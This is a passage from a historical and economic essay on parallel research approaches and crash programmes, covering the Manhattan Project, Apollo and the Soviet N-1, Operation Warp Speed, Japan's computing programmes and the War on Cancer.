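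Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, put this advice into mathematical form, three years before his study of the transistor. The core of the argument is a simple probability. If each of *n* approaches has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each approach has a 30 per cent chance.

| Approaches | Chance that at least one works | Gain from the last one added | Chance with a shared risk |
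|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points | 49% |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points | 72% |

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers concluded that extra approaches add little beyond three or four. For example, if success is worth $1 billion and each approach costs $100 million, the fourth approach raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, which is worth just over $100 million. The fifth adds only about $72 million, so the sponsor should stop at four. If success were worth $5 billion, the same calculation would justify eight.

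The best number of attempts also depends on the odds and cost of each one. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, worked out a case closer to drug discovery, in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials have to start together, the most profitable number is 108, and there is still a one in three chance that they all fail. DuPont's chemists were in a similar position in 1934, when they made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further. RAND's rule of three or four suits expensive prototypes that each have a fair chance of working.

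The last column of the table assumes a one in five chance that a shared problem defeats every approach, while each approach's overall chance of success stays at 30 per cent. Five approaches then give a 72 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, instead of 83, and no number of approaches can raise it above 80. Scherer points out that an organisation may create a shared cause of failure itself by favouring the same broad kind of solution in all its projects.

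Nelson's 1961 paper added time and money, using an example that Scherer recounts. An air force wants a new fighter and can build one or more prototypes at once, each costing $10 million and taking 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 per cent chance of turning out well. Finishing the aircraft from a good prototype costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing it from a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The air force finishes only one aircraft, and chooses a good prototype if it has one.

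| Prototypes | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Two prototypes are both quicker and cheaper than one, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a design that is expensive to finish. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, once insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In this example, his claim holds for the second prototype, but each later one adds to the total cost. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. A fourth is worth building only if a month's delay costs more than about $2.2 million.

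Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. The air force could build one, see how it turned out, and build another only if the first disappointed. Trying up to three in turn costs $80.4 million on average, about $10 million less than building three together, but takes 19 months longer. Building in parallel therefore mainly saves time. If finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars, the air force should try its prototypes one after another.

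### From seven separation methods to three

Nelson used the atomic bomb to illustrate his model, in which a sponsor buys several cheap prototypes and finishes one. The Manhattan Project's managers did not follow this model closely, since they built full-scale factories for several methods.

Scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium by 1941, and the Manhattan Project eventually used three. In May 1942 officials were backing five ways of producing material for a bomb, including plutonium, and expected each to cost about $100 million. The three largest each cost about four or five times as much. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, thought all five equally promising in May, but he expected unforeseen delays to put some six months or a year behind the others. Anyone who dropped a few then might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

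Groves could not even tell how large the factories should be. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the right figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

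By November 1942 the managers had decided to go from research to full-scale production without a pilot stage. They still built some pilot plants, but they did not wait for the results. DuPont designed the plutonium works at Hanford at the same time as X-10, a small reactor at Oak Ridge. X-10 started up in November 1943, almost eleven months before production began at Hanford, and the project got an important warning from it.

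### The turn to implosion

Los Alamos pursued parallel approaches to the bomb itself. The gun design fires one piece of nuclear material into another, while implosion uses explosives to crush a ball of it. The laboratory put most of its effort into a plutonium gun, because its scientists could easily adapt a working plutonium gun for uranium. Oppenheimer assigned a small group to implosion as a backup. A still smaller group studied the "Super", a fusion bomb that he did not expect to be ready during the war.

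In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the X-10 reactor. Atoms in this plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron at Berkeley. At that rate the chain reaction would start too early, and by July the project's leaders accepted that a gun-type plutonium bomb would never work. Without X-10 they might not have found out until Hanford's plutonium arrived, at least five months after the first warning.

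Both of the main uranium plants were also in trouble that spring. The project had too little uranium for its gun design and would soon have plutonium that no bomb could use. Having two materials and two designs gave it limited protection, because they were not interchangeable. Suppose each material and each design has an even chance of working. If either design can use either material, the chance of getting a bomb is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent. If each design works with only one material, there are two complete routes, each with a 25 per cent chance, and the chance of getting a bomb falls to 44 per cent.

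Within two weeks, Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He was careful about closing down work on the plutonium gun, since the measurements were new and might be wrong. He told Groves that for the next month the staff should be able to restart that work without losing more than a month.

The backup, implosion, was far from ready. The plutonium had to collapse evenly from every side, which nobody had achieved. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the people testing implosion lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an established organisation. But a small group had been working on the problem for a year, with useful suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing. The managers settled the design around the end of February 1945, less than five months before the test.

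### Combining the methods

For uranium, the managers eventually combined enrichment methods instead of choosing one. The project had passed over thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using a difference in temperature, because it could not enrich uranium to weapons grade. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant.

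An electromagnetic plant can process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed roughly doubles its output. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed that the best order for the enrichment processes was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, which was expensive to run but still worked well at high purity.

Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed the possibility of combining them because they assumed that managers pick one option from a fixed list. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer combined options, added one that the project had rejected, and moved staff from one to another. The separation methods were unusually easy to combine because each plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium. Rival engine or bomb designs usually can't be combined in this way. Lenfle thinks the combination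 very probably saved the uranium bomb. It certainly helped, but nobody can say how much later the bomb would have been ready without it.

In hindsight, the Manhattan Project could have done without the uranium route, which cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Ord notes that the first bombs of the two types were ready within three days of each other. But nobody could have known in the summer of 1944 that the uranium route would prove unnecessary, because there was no working design for a plutonium bomb.

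### The abandoned centrifuge

The managers also gave up the gas centrifuge, which later became the best separation method. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards. In December 1941 the programme's leaders ranked it and gaseous diffusion as the two most promising methods. By late October 1942 Conant was calling it the "weakest horse", according to the Nuclear Museum, and officials cancelled its production plant in November. Its supporters repeatedly tried to revive it.

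After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work, and the machines became about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord describes the necessary changes as fairly minor uses of existing engineering, such as balancing the spinning tube on a needle and letting it move in a loose, damped bearing. He thinks the wartime teams chose a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted it. If he is right, the project tried enough separation methods but should have tested more centrifuge designs.

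Groves still had good reason not to build a centrifuge factory in 1942, since the machines didn't work and he had little time. But a small research team would have cost very little. Work on implosion continued despite its low ranking because Oppenheimer kept a few people on it, and work on thermal diffusion continued because the Navy was paying for it. Both were available in 1944 when the managers needed them. Unpromising options don't always become useful so soon, and the group working on the Super contributed no usable weapon during the war.

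### Polaris and Operation Warp Speed

Polaris, the US Navy's programme to launch ballistic missiles from submerged submarines, began in late 1955 and had its first submarine on patrol five years later. Admirers gave much of the credit to a planning method called PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners using PERT chart all the tasks and estimate how long each will take, to find the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date.

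Harvey Sapolsky came to a different conclusion in his history *The Polaris System Development* (1972). He found that the engineers made little use of PERT and argued that it served mainly to persuade Congress and the rest of the government that the programme was under control, so that they interfered less. If he is right, Polaris's success is poor evidence for detailed planning. It isn't strong evidence for parallel approaches either, because the Navy supported competing contractors on some components but also had generous funding and accepted a first missile with a shorter range than it had wanted.

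Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, is a clearer test. In 2020 the government backed six main candidates, two from each of three technologies. One pair used messenger RNA to give cells instructions for making a viral protein, another used harmless viruses to carry the instructions, and the third contained the protein itself. The government also paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, so it overlapped stages too.

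American regulators authorised both messenger-RNA vaccines in December 2020 and one of the virus-based vaccines in February 2021. They authorised only one of the two protein vaccines, and not until July 2022. Protein vaccines were the most familiar of the three technologies, so a government that chose one technology at the start might well have chosen the slowest. The programme deserves only part of the credit, because Pfizer and its partner BioNTech developed their vaccine without its research money, and its main contribution to them was a large advance order. All six candidates also targeted the virus's spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if that had been a poor target.

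### Why project managers came to prefer phases

Parallel approaches disappeared from writing on project management in the late 1960s. The profession adopted a phased model, in which managers define the goal and the system at the outset and approve each stage before the next begins. *Lost Roots*, by Lenfle and Loch, contrasts this model with how the profession's founding projects worked. Lloyd (2013), in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, summarises Lenfle and Loch as saying that the Manhattan Project and the Atlas and Polaris missile projects did not use phased management, although many people trace it to them.

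The change had much to do with the American defence department. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, wanted tighter control of costs and a clear definition of each weapon before full development began. His officials made more strategic decisions centrally and left project managers to carry them out. Lenfle and Loch complain that project management ended up in an "order taker niche", executing moderately novel projects with clear missions.

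Congress later found waste in Cold War weapons, which was a reason for this caution, but it blamed overlapping stages, not parallel approaches. A sponsor can avoid overlapping stages and still pursue several approaches at once. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) recommended separating research from demonstration and advised against concentrating all the effort on one project. The early reactor programme had included many designs, so a single failure did not disrupt the rest.

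Phased control works well when the work is familiar. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, give the example of a cruise ship, which may need 2,000 people from 500 subcontractors but has a well-understood design. Phased control worked badly for Circored, a new kind of plant that used hot hydrogen to process iron ore. The companies behind it had drawn up detailed lists of risks, but when they started the plant in 1999, the listed problems hardly occurred and unexpected faults kept occurring instead. Getting the plant to work took two years and a change of leadership.

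Parallel approaches would not have helped much with Circored unless the companies could afford a second plant. They are more practical when a trial is cheap compared with what follows, which is probably why the American military still uses them for fighter aircraft. In the 1990s it paid for competing full-scale prototypes before choosing the designs that became the F-22 and the F-35.

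## Commitment, authority and information in programmes that succeeded and failed

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had powerful central management and enormous budgets, and both succeeded. This doesn't show that either advantage explains their success, because programmes that failed may have had them too. The wartime bomb projects include failures to compare them with. Five powers started from the same published physics in 1939, and only the American project succeeded in time. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment".

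The comparison is rough because the five economies differed greatly in size, Britain joined the American project, Soviet spies copied it, and air raids disrupted work in Germany and Japan but not in Tennessee.

Ord divides the route to an atomic bomb into steps every country needed and steps that had substitutes. Every country needed the idea of a chain reaction and a major political commitment. After that, either uranium-235 or plutonium would do, and a plutonium reactor could use either graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. A country could therefore still build a bomb after making a mistake about graphite, but not if its government refused to pay for factories.

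### The American delay

On 11 October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs met President Roosevelt to discuss a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium, according to the Department of Energy. A committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, met ten days later. Atomic Archive reports that the committee recommended limited funding and that private foundations kept paying for most of the research. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history from 1945, reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard did most of the early lobbying, and that American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a source of weapons.

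Ord says the American programme also went two years without considering fast neutrons, which a bomb has to use. Slow neutrons seemed the natural choice because they split uranium-235 most easily, but the heat of a slow-neutron reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split, and the bomb would fizzle.

In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235. A French physicist had published a figure of 44 tons the year before, for a different arrangement. The new estimate was too low, but it made a bomb look possible, and the British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate.

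The committee's report of July 1941 was fairly accurate about the weapon but greatly underestimated its cost. The committee expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. The running cost per bomb was about seventy times the estimate. The report might have persuaded fewer people if its cost estimates had been more accurate.

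Briggs put the British papers in his safe and did not show them to his committee. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to Washington in late August. He called himself "amazed and distressed", according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. He took the news to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and the two pressed for action.

Oliphant's visit probably brought the decision forward by a few months at most, because he was not the only channel for the British findings. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the committee's work, received a draft from his London office in July. Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for the latest American review to finish, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush's adviser James Conant had argued for shelving uranium until after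 the war. The Nuclear Museum quotes him on changing his mind that September, once he had seen plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon".

The United States spent two years, from October 1939 to October 1941, under a weak committee. Ord counts three years, because the large budgets came only with Groves's appointment in September 1942. A better committee could not have saved all of this time. Before February 1940 nobody had calculated that a fast-neutron bomb could be small, so a well-funded programme might have spent its money on the wrong design.

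### Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union

Britain had the best information in 1941 but could not realistically use it alone, because the war was already taking all its resources and German bombers could reach any factory it built.

Japan's army and navy ran separate atomic bomb projects. The country had about a hundred researchers working on them and was short of uranium. Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki (2005), in *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan*, compare the scientists' motives and the support they received in the two countries. In 1943 a panel of physicists advising the navy concluded that a bomb was possible in principle. They also judged, reasonably but wrongly, that even the United States would probably not build one during the war.

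The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but cut it back when Germany invaded. Its physicists had measured graphite correctly, but they considered only reactors that mixed uranium evenly with the graphite or heavy water, and calculated that these would need enriched uranium. Lumps of natural uranium spaced in a lattice would have worked. The physicists realised this only after they learned through espionage in 1943 that others were building such reactors. At that point the programme had about twenty scientists.

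### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany's war office had a secret project by the spring of 1939, months before Briggs's committee met. In April 1942 a German test reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. But the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction or began building the factories.

One explanation is scientific error. German measurements made graphite look useless, probably because the samples were impure, so the project depended on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord writes that the Germans never found the mistake. Some historians say the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced it to impurities, and that the army then judged pure graphite too expensive when Norway could supply heavy water. British scientists made the same error about graphite but still recommended a uranium bomb.

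What the German scientists said after the war is better evidence of error. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten of them and secretly recorded their conversations. When Werner Heisenberg, the best known, heard about Hiroshima, he at first said that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He corrected himself within days, which suggests that he could have done the calculation properly but never had. Yet a German army report of February 1942 had estimated roughly 10 to 100 kilograms, so somebody in the project had a usable figure.

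Another explanation is that German officials made a sensible decision. In early 1942 the army concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and it reduced its support. The Americans made the opposite decision in the same months, partly because they expected a longer war and feared that Germany was ahead. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that he offered the physicists money in June 1942 and was surprised how little they could use. His memoirs are self-serving, but Heisenberg said something similar at Farm Hall, where he said he thought the scientists would not have had the moral courage that spring to ask for 120,000 workers.

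Judging by the American timetable, the army's forecast was probably right about Germany. Groves needed 34 months from his appointment to the first test. At the same pace, a German crash programme that began in February 1942 would have finished in December 1944, five months before Germany surrendered. That left very little room for delay, and the Germans would have been working under bombing and with fewer scientists.

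This depends partly on the remaining explanation, that Germany lacked the resources. Ord rejects it, arguing that Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. That comparison is doubtful, because Michael Neufeld's history of the rocket programme puts its cost at about two billion marks, or half a billion dollars, a quarter of the American figure. The burden on the smaller German economy was similar, though. Germany had chosen rockets, and it probably could not have afforded a second programme of this kind.

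Germany had also driven away many of the scientists it needed. Ord counts fourteen physicists and chemists with past or future Nobel prizes who left soon after Hitler came to power. About half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated, and several, including Peierls, helped the Allies.

The decision of 1942 explains Germany's failure to build a bomb better than the errors do. Better graphite would have given Germany a reactor sooner, but a bomb still needed factories that nobody had agreed to build. The errors mattered indirectly, because a working reactor in 1942 would have been the strongest argument for spending more. Heisenberg later saw the result of April 1942 as a missed chance to make that argument.

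Weak authority made even the small project less efficient. By 1943 Kurt Diebner's group had found that uranium cubes worked better than the flat plates Heisenberg's group was using, but Heisenberg's group kept using plates until the last months of the war. Meanwhile, both groups competed for the same scarce uranium and heavy water. Neither the project's official head nor the physicist Walther Gerlach, who replaced him late in 1943, made the groups pool their materials.

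### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

Groves, by contrast, had complete authority over his programme. Norris recounts that in 1958 Groves published rules for crash programmes, the first of which was to put one man in charge and give him absolute power. Groves kept his headquarters small, did most business by telephone or in person, and set deadlines he was sure nobody could meet, to keep people from easing off. The rules are his own account of why he succeeded, and some of them, such as impossible deadlines, have surely featured in many failures too.

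His list also included compartmentalisation, which meant that each person learned only what he needed for his own job. Groves wanted it for security, but Norris says it also kept people's minds on their work. Oppenheimer obtained a partial exemption for Los Alamos. The Army isolated the laboratory on a remote plateau and censored its mail, and in return the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem among themselves, including at a weekly colloquium.

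Nobody measured what either policy did to the project's speed, but the physicist Richard Feynman described something close to a before-and-after comparison. Young army recruits at Los Alamos were running calculations for the implosion bomb on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to tell them, and they solved nine in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. He had also just taken over the group, and they began running several problems through the machines at once, so we can't credit the whole improvement to openness. But he says the recruits devised many of the new methods themselves once they understood the purpose.

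Workers' ignorance could endanger them as well as slow their work. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's engineers, who then redesigned parts of the process.

Thermal diffusion may have been the most damaging example. The Army's project largely kept the Navy at a distance, and Oppenheimer did not appreciate the results of Abelson's Navy work until the spring of 1944. Groves later wrote that he would have built a bigger and better plant much sooner if he had understood what the process could do. But some of the delay was due to misjudgement, because his advisers had known about Abelson's method and dismissed it.

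Szilard made the strongest claim, telling Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the work by about eighteen months. In 1940, he said, different people held the facts that pointed to a uranium-235 bomb and could not compare them. Eighteen months is roughly the time between Frisch and Peierls's calculation and Roosevelt's decision. But Szilard disliked Groves intensely, and the delay he described happened before Groves arrived, so his testimony is better evidence against Briggs's locking reports in his safe than against the Army's rules.

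Most of these stories come from physicists, who resented the restrictions and did the kind of work that suffers most from them. Much of the work at Oak Ridge went well without the workers knowing its purpose. Young women with no scientific training operated the electromagnetic plant by keeping needles within marked limits, and in one trial they produced more than a team of scientists, who kept stopping to investigate fluctuations. In Ord's terms, compartmentalisation probably did little harm to grind and a good deal to insight. Groves's compromise gave the most freedom to the site that depended most on insight.

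Keeping work secret from outsiders also weakened the checks on it. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the worry seriously, and further calculations convinced the group that it would not happen. They were right, but Ord points out that no outsider could review the work. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to a hydrogen bomb's explosion, and the test was three times as powerful as predicted.

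### Apollo and the Soviet Moon rocket

The Moon programmes were more closely matched than the bomb projects, since both superpowers had capable rocket engineers. The Soviet Union started ahead, launching the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into orbit in 1961.

NASA's methods became known as systems management. A central programme office kept an approved design for every part of the rocket and spacecraft. An engineer who wanted to change a part had to show a control board how the change would affect the weight, cost, schedule and neighbouring parts, and the board could refuse it. The procedure slowed each change, but it meant that the people building the lunar lander learned about a heavier engine before it arrived.

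Much of Apollo's management approach came from the Air Force's missile programmes. In September 1963 George Mueller took charge of human spaceflight at NASA, and two of his staff soon told him that the first landing attempt was unlikely before late 1971. He brought in Air Force officers, including General Samuel Phillips, to run Apollo. He also ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight of the Saturn V would use every stage live instead of adding live stages one launch at a time. The landing came in July 1969, more than two years earlier than his staff had expected. Their forecast may have been too pessimistic, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much good management helped.

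NASA's system did not prevent disaster. Phillips reported serious problems at the Apollo spacecraft's main contractor in 1965, and in January 1967 a fire in a capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test.

Soviet leaders did not approve a crewed Moon landing until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had been developing the N-1 rocket since the early 1960s without a firm mission for it. If the Soviet Union had then taken as long as the United States, it would have landed in October 1972. The late start is enough to explain why it lost the race, but not why it never landed anyone on the Moon.

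Siddiqi (2014) argues in *Fighting Each Other* that historians wrongly assumed Soviet engineers worked in as centralised a way as the state was run. Valentin Glushko, who designed the best Soviet rocket engines, disagreed with Korolev over the N-1's propellants. Glushko preferred propellants that could be stored in a missile for years, while Korolev wanted supercold ones that could lift more. Both had good technical reasons, but they stopped cooperating, and Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who was new to rocket engines.

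A commission had ruled for Kuznetsov in 1962, which would have settled the matter in the American system. Glushko instead joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, and in 1967 they won approval for a rival Moon rocket. Chelomei also had a programme to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. According to Siddiqi's earlier history, published by NASA, Korolev tried to merge this programme with the landing programme in 1965 but only partly succeeded. The two kept different rockets and spacecraft. Korolev himself chose a heavier guidance system from an old ally, even though his engineers had warned that it would delay the flight around the Moon by two or three years.

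Groves also pursued parallel approaches, and they served him well, but the Soviet programme had no one who could reliably close a losing option or combine it with a better one. The rivals also drew on the same small budget. The military preferred missiles, and the defence minister said in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. The landing programme cost $12 billion to $13.5 billion by Siddiqi's rough conversion, about half as much as Apollo.

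The shortage of money and time led to the decision that probably doomed the N-1. Its first stage had thirty engines, compared with five much larger ones on the Saturn V. If each engine has a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is

Saturn V: 0.99^5 = 95 per cent

N-1: 0.99^30 = 74 per cent

These are the odds that the N-1's control system would have to cope with an engine failure, not the odds of losing the rocket, which could fly with a few engines shut down. Thirty engines also shake one another, share pipework and can damage their neighbours, and engineers cannot discover these problems by testing engines singly. NASA had fired all five Saturn engines together on the ground before the first flight, but Soviet engineers never did the same with the N-1's complete first stage. RussianSpaceWeb attributes this to the stage's size, while Air & Space Magazine blames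 the cost and time of building a test facility. Both are probably right, since a stage too big to move needs an expensive stand at the launch site.

One of Korolev's deputies resigned in 1964 over the missing tests. The N-1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before the first stage had finished burning. The second flight, in July 1969, destroyed a launch pad.

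Kuznetsov kept improving his engines after the Moon landing programme had lost its support. In ground tests, forty of the newer engines ran without failure for an average of at least 7,000 seconds, though they needed to run for only 600. The Soviet Union evidently could have built reliable engines for a Moon rocket, but it didn't decide early enough to pay for finding the faults in ground tests.

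### Goals beyond the state of knowledge

Good management cannot help much when nobody knows what to build. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran two computing programmes that show the difference this knowledge makes. The first, from 1976 to 1980, brought together five rival companies to develop manufacturing methods for advanced memory chips. The companies knew what kind of chip to aim for because IBM was already working towards one. The programme cost about 70 billion yen, and by the early 1980s Japanese firms led the world in memory chips, though they might have caught up without it.

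In 1982 the same ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and use ordinary language. It cost the government about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million. The planners assumed that intelligence was mainly the ability to draw logical conclusions quickly, so they designed machines with hundreds of processors for logic programming. They set a target of at least 100 million logical steps per second.

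The engineers roughly reached that target by 1992. But the machines could not hold a conversation or do much else that customers wanted, and ordinary computers had become so fast that few people needed special hardware. The project trained many researchers and produced useful work on parallel programming. Its planners had committed at the start to one theory of how to make computers intelligent, and more money would mostly have bought faster machines with the same limitations.

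The American War on Cancer had a much larger budget and a vaguer goal. In January 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put men on the Moon, and he signed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $815 million in 1977. Campaigners had spoken of a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that an all-out effort would be like going to the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

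The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It then fell by about a third over the next three decades, partly because of better treatment, earlier detection and less smoking. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith judged the long effort to improve treatment a qualified failure and recommended more work on prevention.

Despite what Nixon's comparison implied, most of the money went to a research portfolio. The institute had tried something closer to a crash programme when it searched for viruses that cause human cancer, using planning charts adapted from the methods of weapons programmes. Most human cancers turned out to have other causes. But research on animal tumour viruses helped to reveal that normal cells contain genes that can make them cancerous, and this discovery later led to new drugs. A manager with a deadline for finding a human virus would have had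 to treat the animal research as a diversion.

One way to judge whether the science is ready before a programme starts is to see whether its planners can list the remaining steps and say what would count as completing each one. In 1942 Groves's advisers could do this for the atomic bomb, although they could not tell him within a factor of ten how much material a bomb needed. Nobody could do it for curing cancer in 1971, as Spiegelman's objection shows, and the Fifth Generation's planners could do it only by assuming that their theory was right.

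### Features and outcomes

| Programme | Basic science at the start | Commitment | Who could settle disputes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb work, 1939–41 | Key idea missing | Small | Weak committee | Little progress |
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | Mostly known | Very large | Groves | Bomb in 34 months |
| German uranium project | Mostly known | Small | Nobody, in practice | No self-sustaining reactor |
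| Apollo | Known | Very large | NASA headquarters | Landing in eight years |
| Soviet Moon landing | Known | Late, about half of Apollo's | Nobody for long | Four failed launches |
| Japanese memory chips | Known | Moderate | Ministry and companies | World lead |
| Fifth Generation | Unknown | Moderate | Project's own institute | Working machines, few uses |
| War on Cancer | Largely unknown | Large | Many separate bodies | No general cure, later fall in deaths |

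The two Japanese programmes come closest to isolating the effect of the state of knowledge, because they had the same ministry and roughly the same budget. But they also differed in demand, since the chip makers had customers waiting and the Fifth Generation's engineers did not.

The American bomb effort is limited evidence about the separate effects of commitment, authority and information, because it gained a workable idea, a huge budget and a forceful chief within about a year, between 1941 and 1942. We can't say how much Groves or Briggs would have achieved with the other's budget. These features also cause one another. Governments pay more when scientists can describe a workable weapon, and an administrator can impose decisions more easily when he controls the money. Korolev had energy and prestige, but he could not outbid the missile programmes or make Glushko build an engine.

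Wealth also complicates the comparison, because both of the very large successes were American. A well-run crash programme in a poor country, or one with divided authority in a rich country, would be more informative. Europe's first attempt at a satellite launcher is close to the second case. In the 1960s Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage of a rocket called Europa, and the organisation coordinating them had little power over any of the three countries. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. In *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), Stephen Johnson blames poor management of the connections between the stages, and he shows that Europeans later succeeded after adopting American methods. But Europa's budget was also a small fraction of Apollo's, and the Europeans who built later rockets could learn from its mistakes.

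## Races, real and mistaken

Fear of a rival helped persuade the American government to pay for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but a government can fear a rival that isn't competing. In some of the best-known twentieth-century races, the two sides responded to each other only part of the time.

### The bomb, the missile gap and the Moon

The race with Germany for the atomic bomb was one-sided after the German army reduced its support in early 1942. German physicists mostly believed they were ahead, and the Americans did not learn how little Germany had done until November 1944, when an intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but the project did not slow down. The first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered, when the factories were already running and the United States was still at war with Japan. Albert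 Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

The American fear of a German atomic bomb was mistaken but understandable, since Germany had started first. Without that fear, the United States would probably not have paid for an untested weapon on such a scale, and the bomb might have arrived years later.

The "missile gap" was an American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence then expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps enough to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 the Americans discovered that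 the Soviet Union had about four in place, compared with about forty American ones.

The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and its mistaken belief that it was in a race helped to start an actual one. The Soviet Union began a large build-up in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The Moon race became real only in 1964, when Soviet leaders approved a landing. Each side then responded to the other. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than planned, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because American intelligence expected a Soviet crew to make the trip first.

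Kennedy wanted a Moon landing more for prestige than for anything astronauts could do there. He told NASA's head in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space", and in 1963 he proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has argued that prestige is a common motive in competition over technology. When countries compete for prestige, the reward for coming second is unusually small. The second country to build an atomic bomb can still use it to deter an enemy, but after 1969 Soviet officials denied that they had ever tried to land a man on the Moon.

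Mistaken races are easy to remember because the mistakes were embarrassing, but governments also underestimate their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it tested one in four years.

### When competitors try hardest

Economists have studied races mainly as contests between companies for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a tiny head start can end the contest. Suppose both companies can see exactly how much work each has left. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still win, so the follower drops out rather than waste its money. The leader can then slow down. The follower has a reason to continue only if it might leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery.

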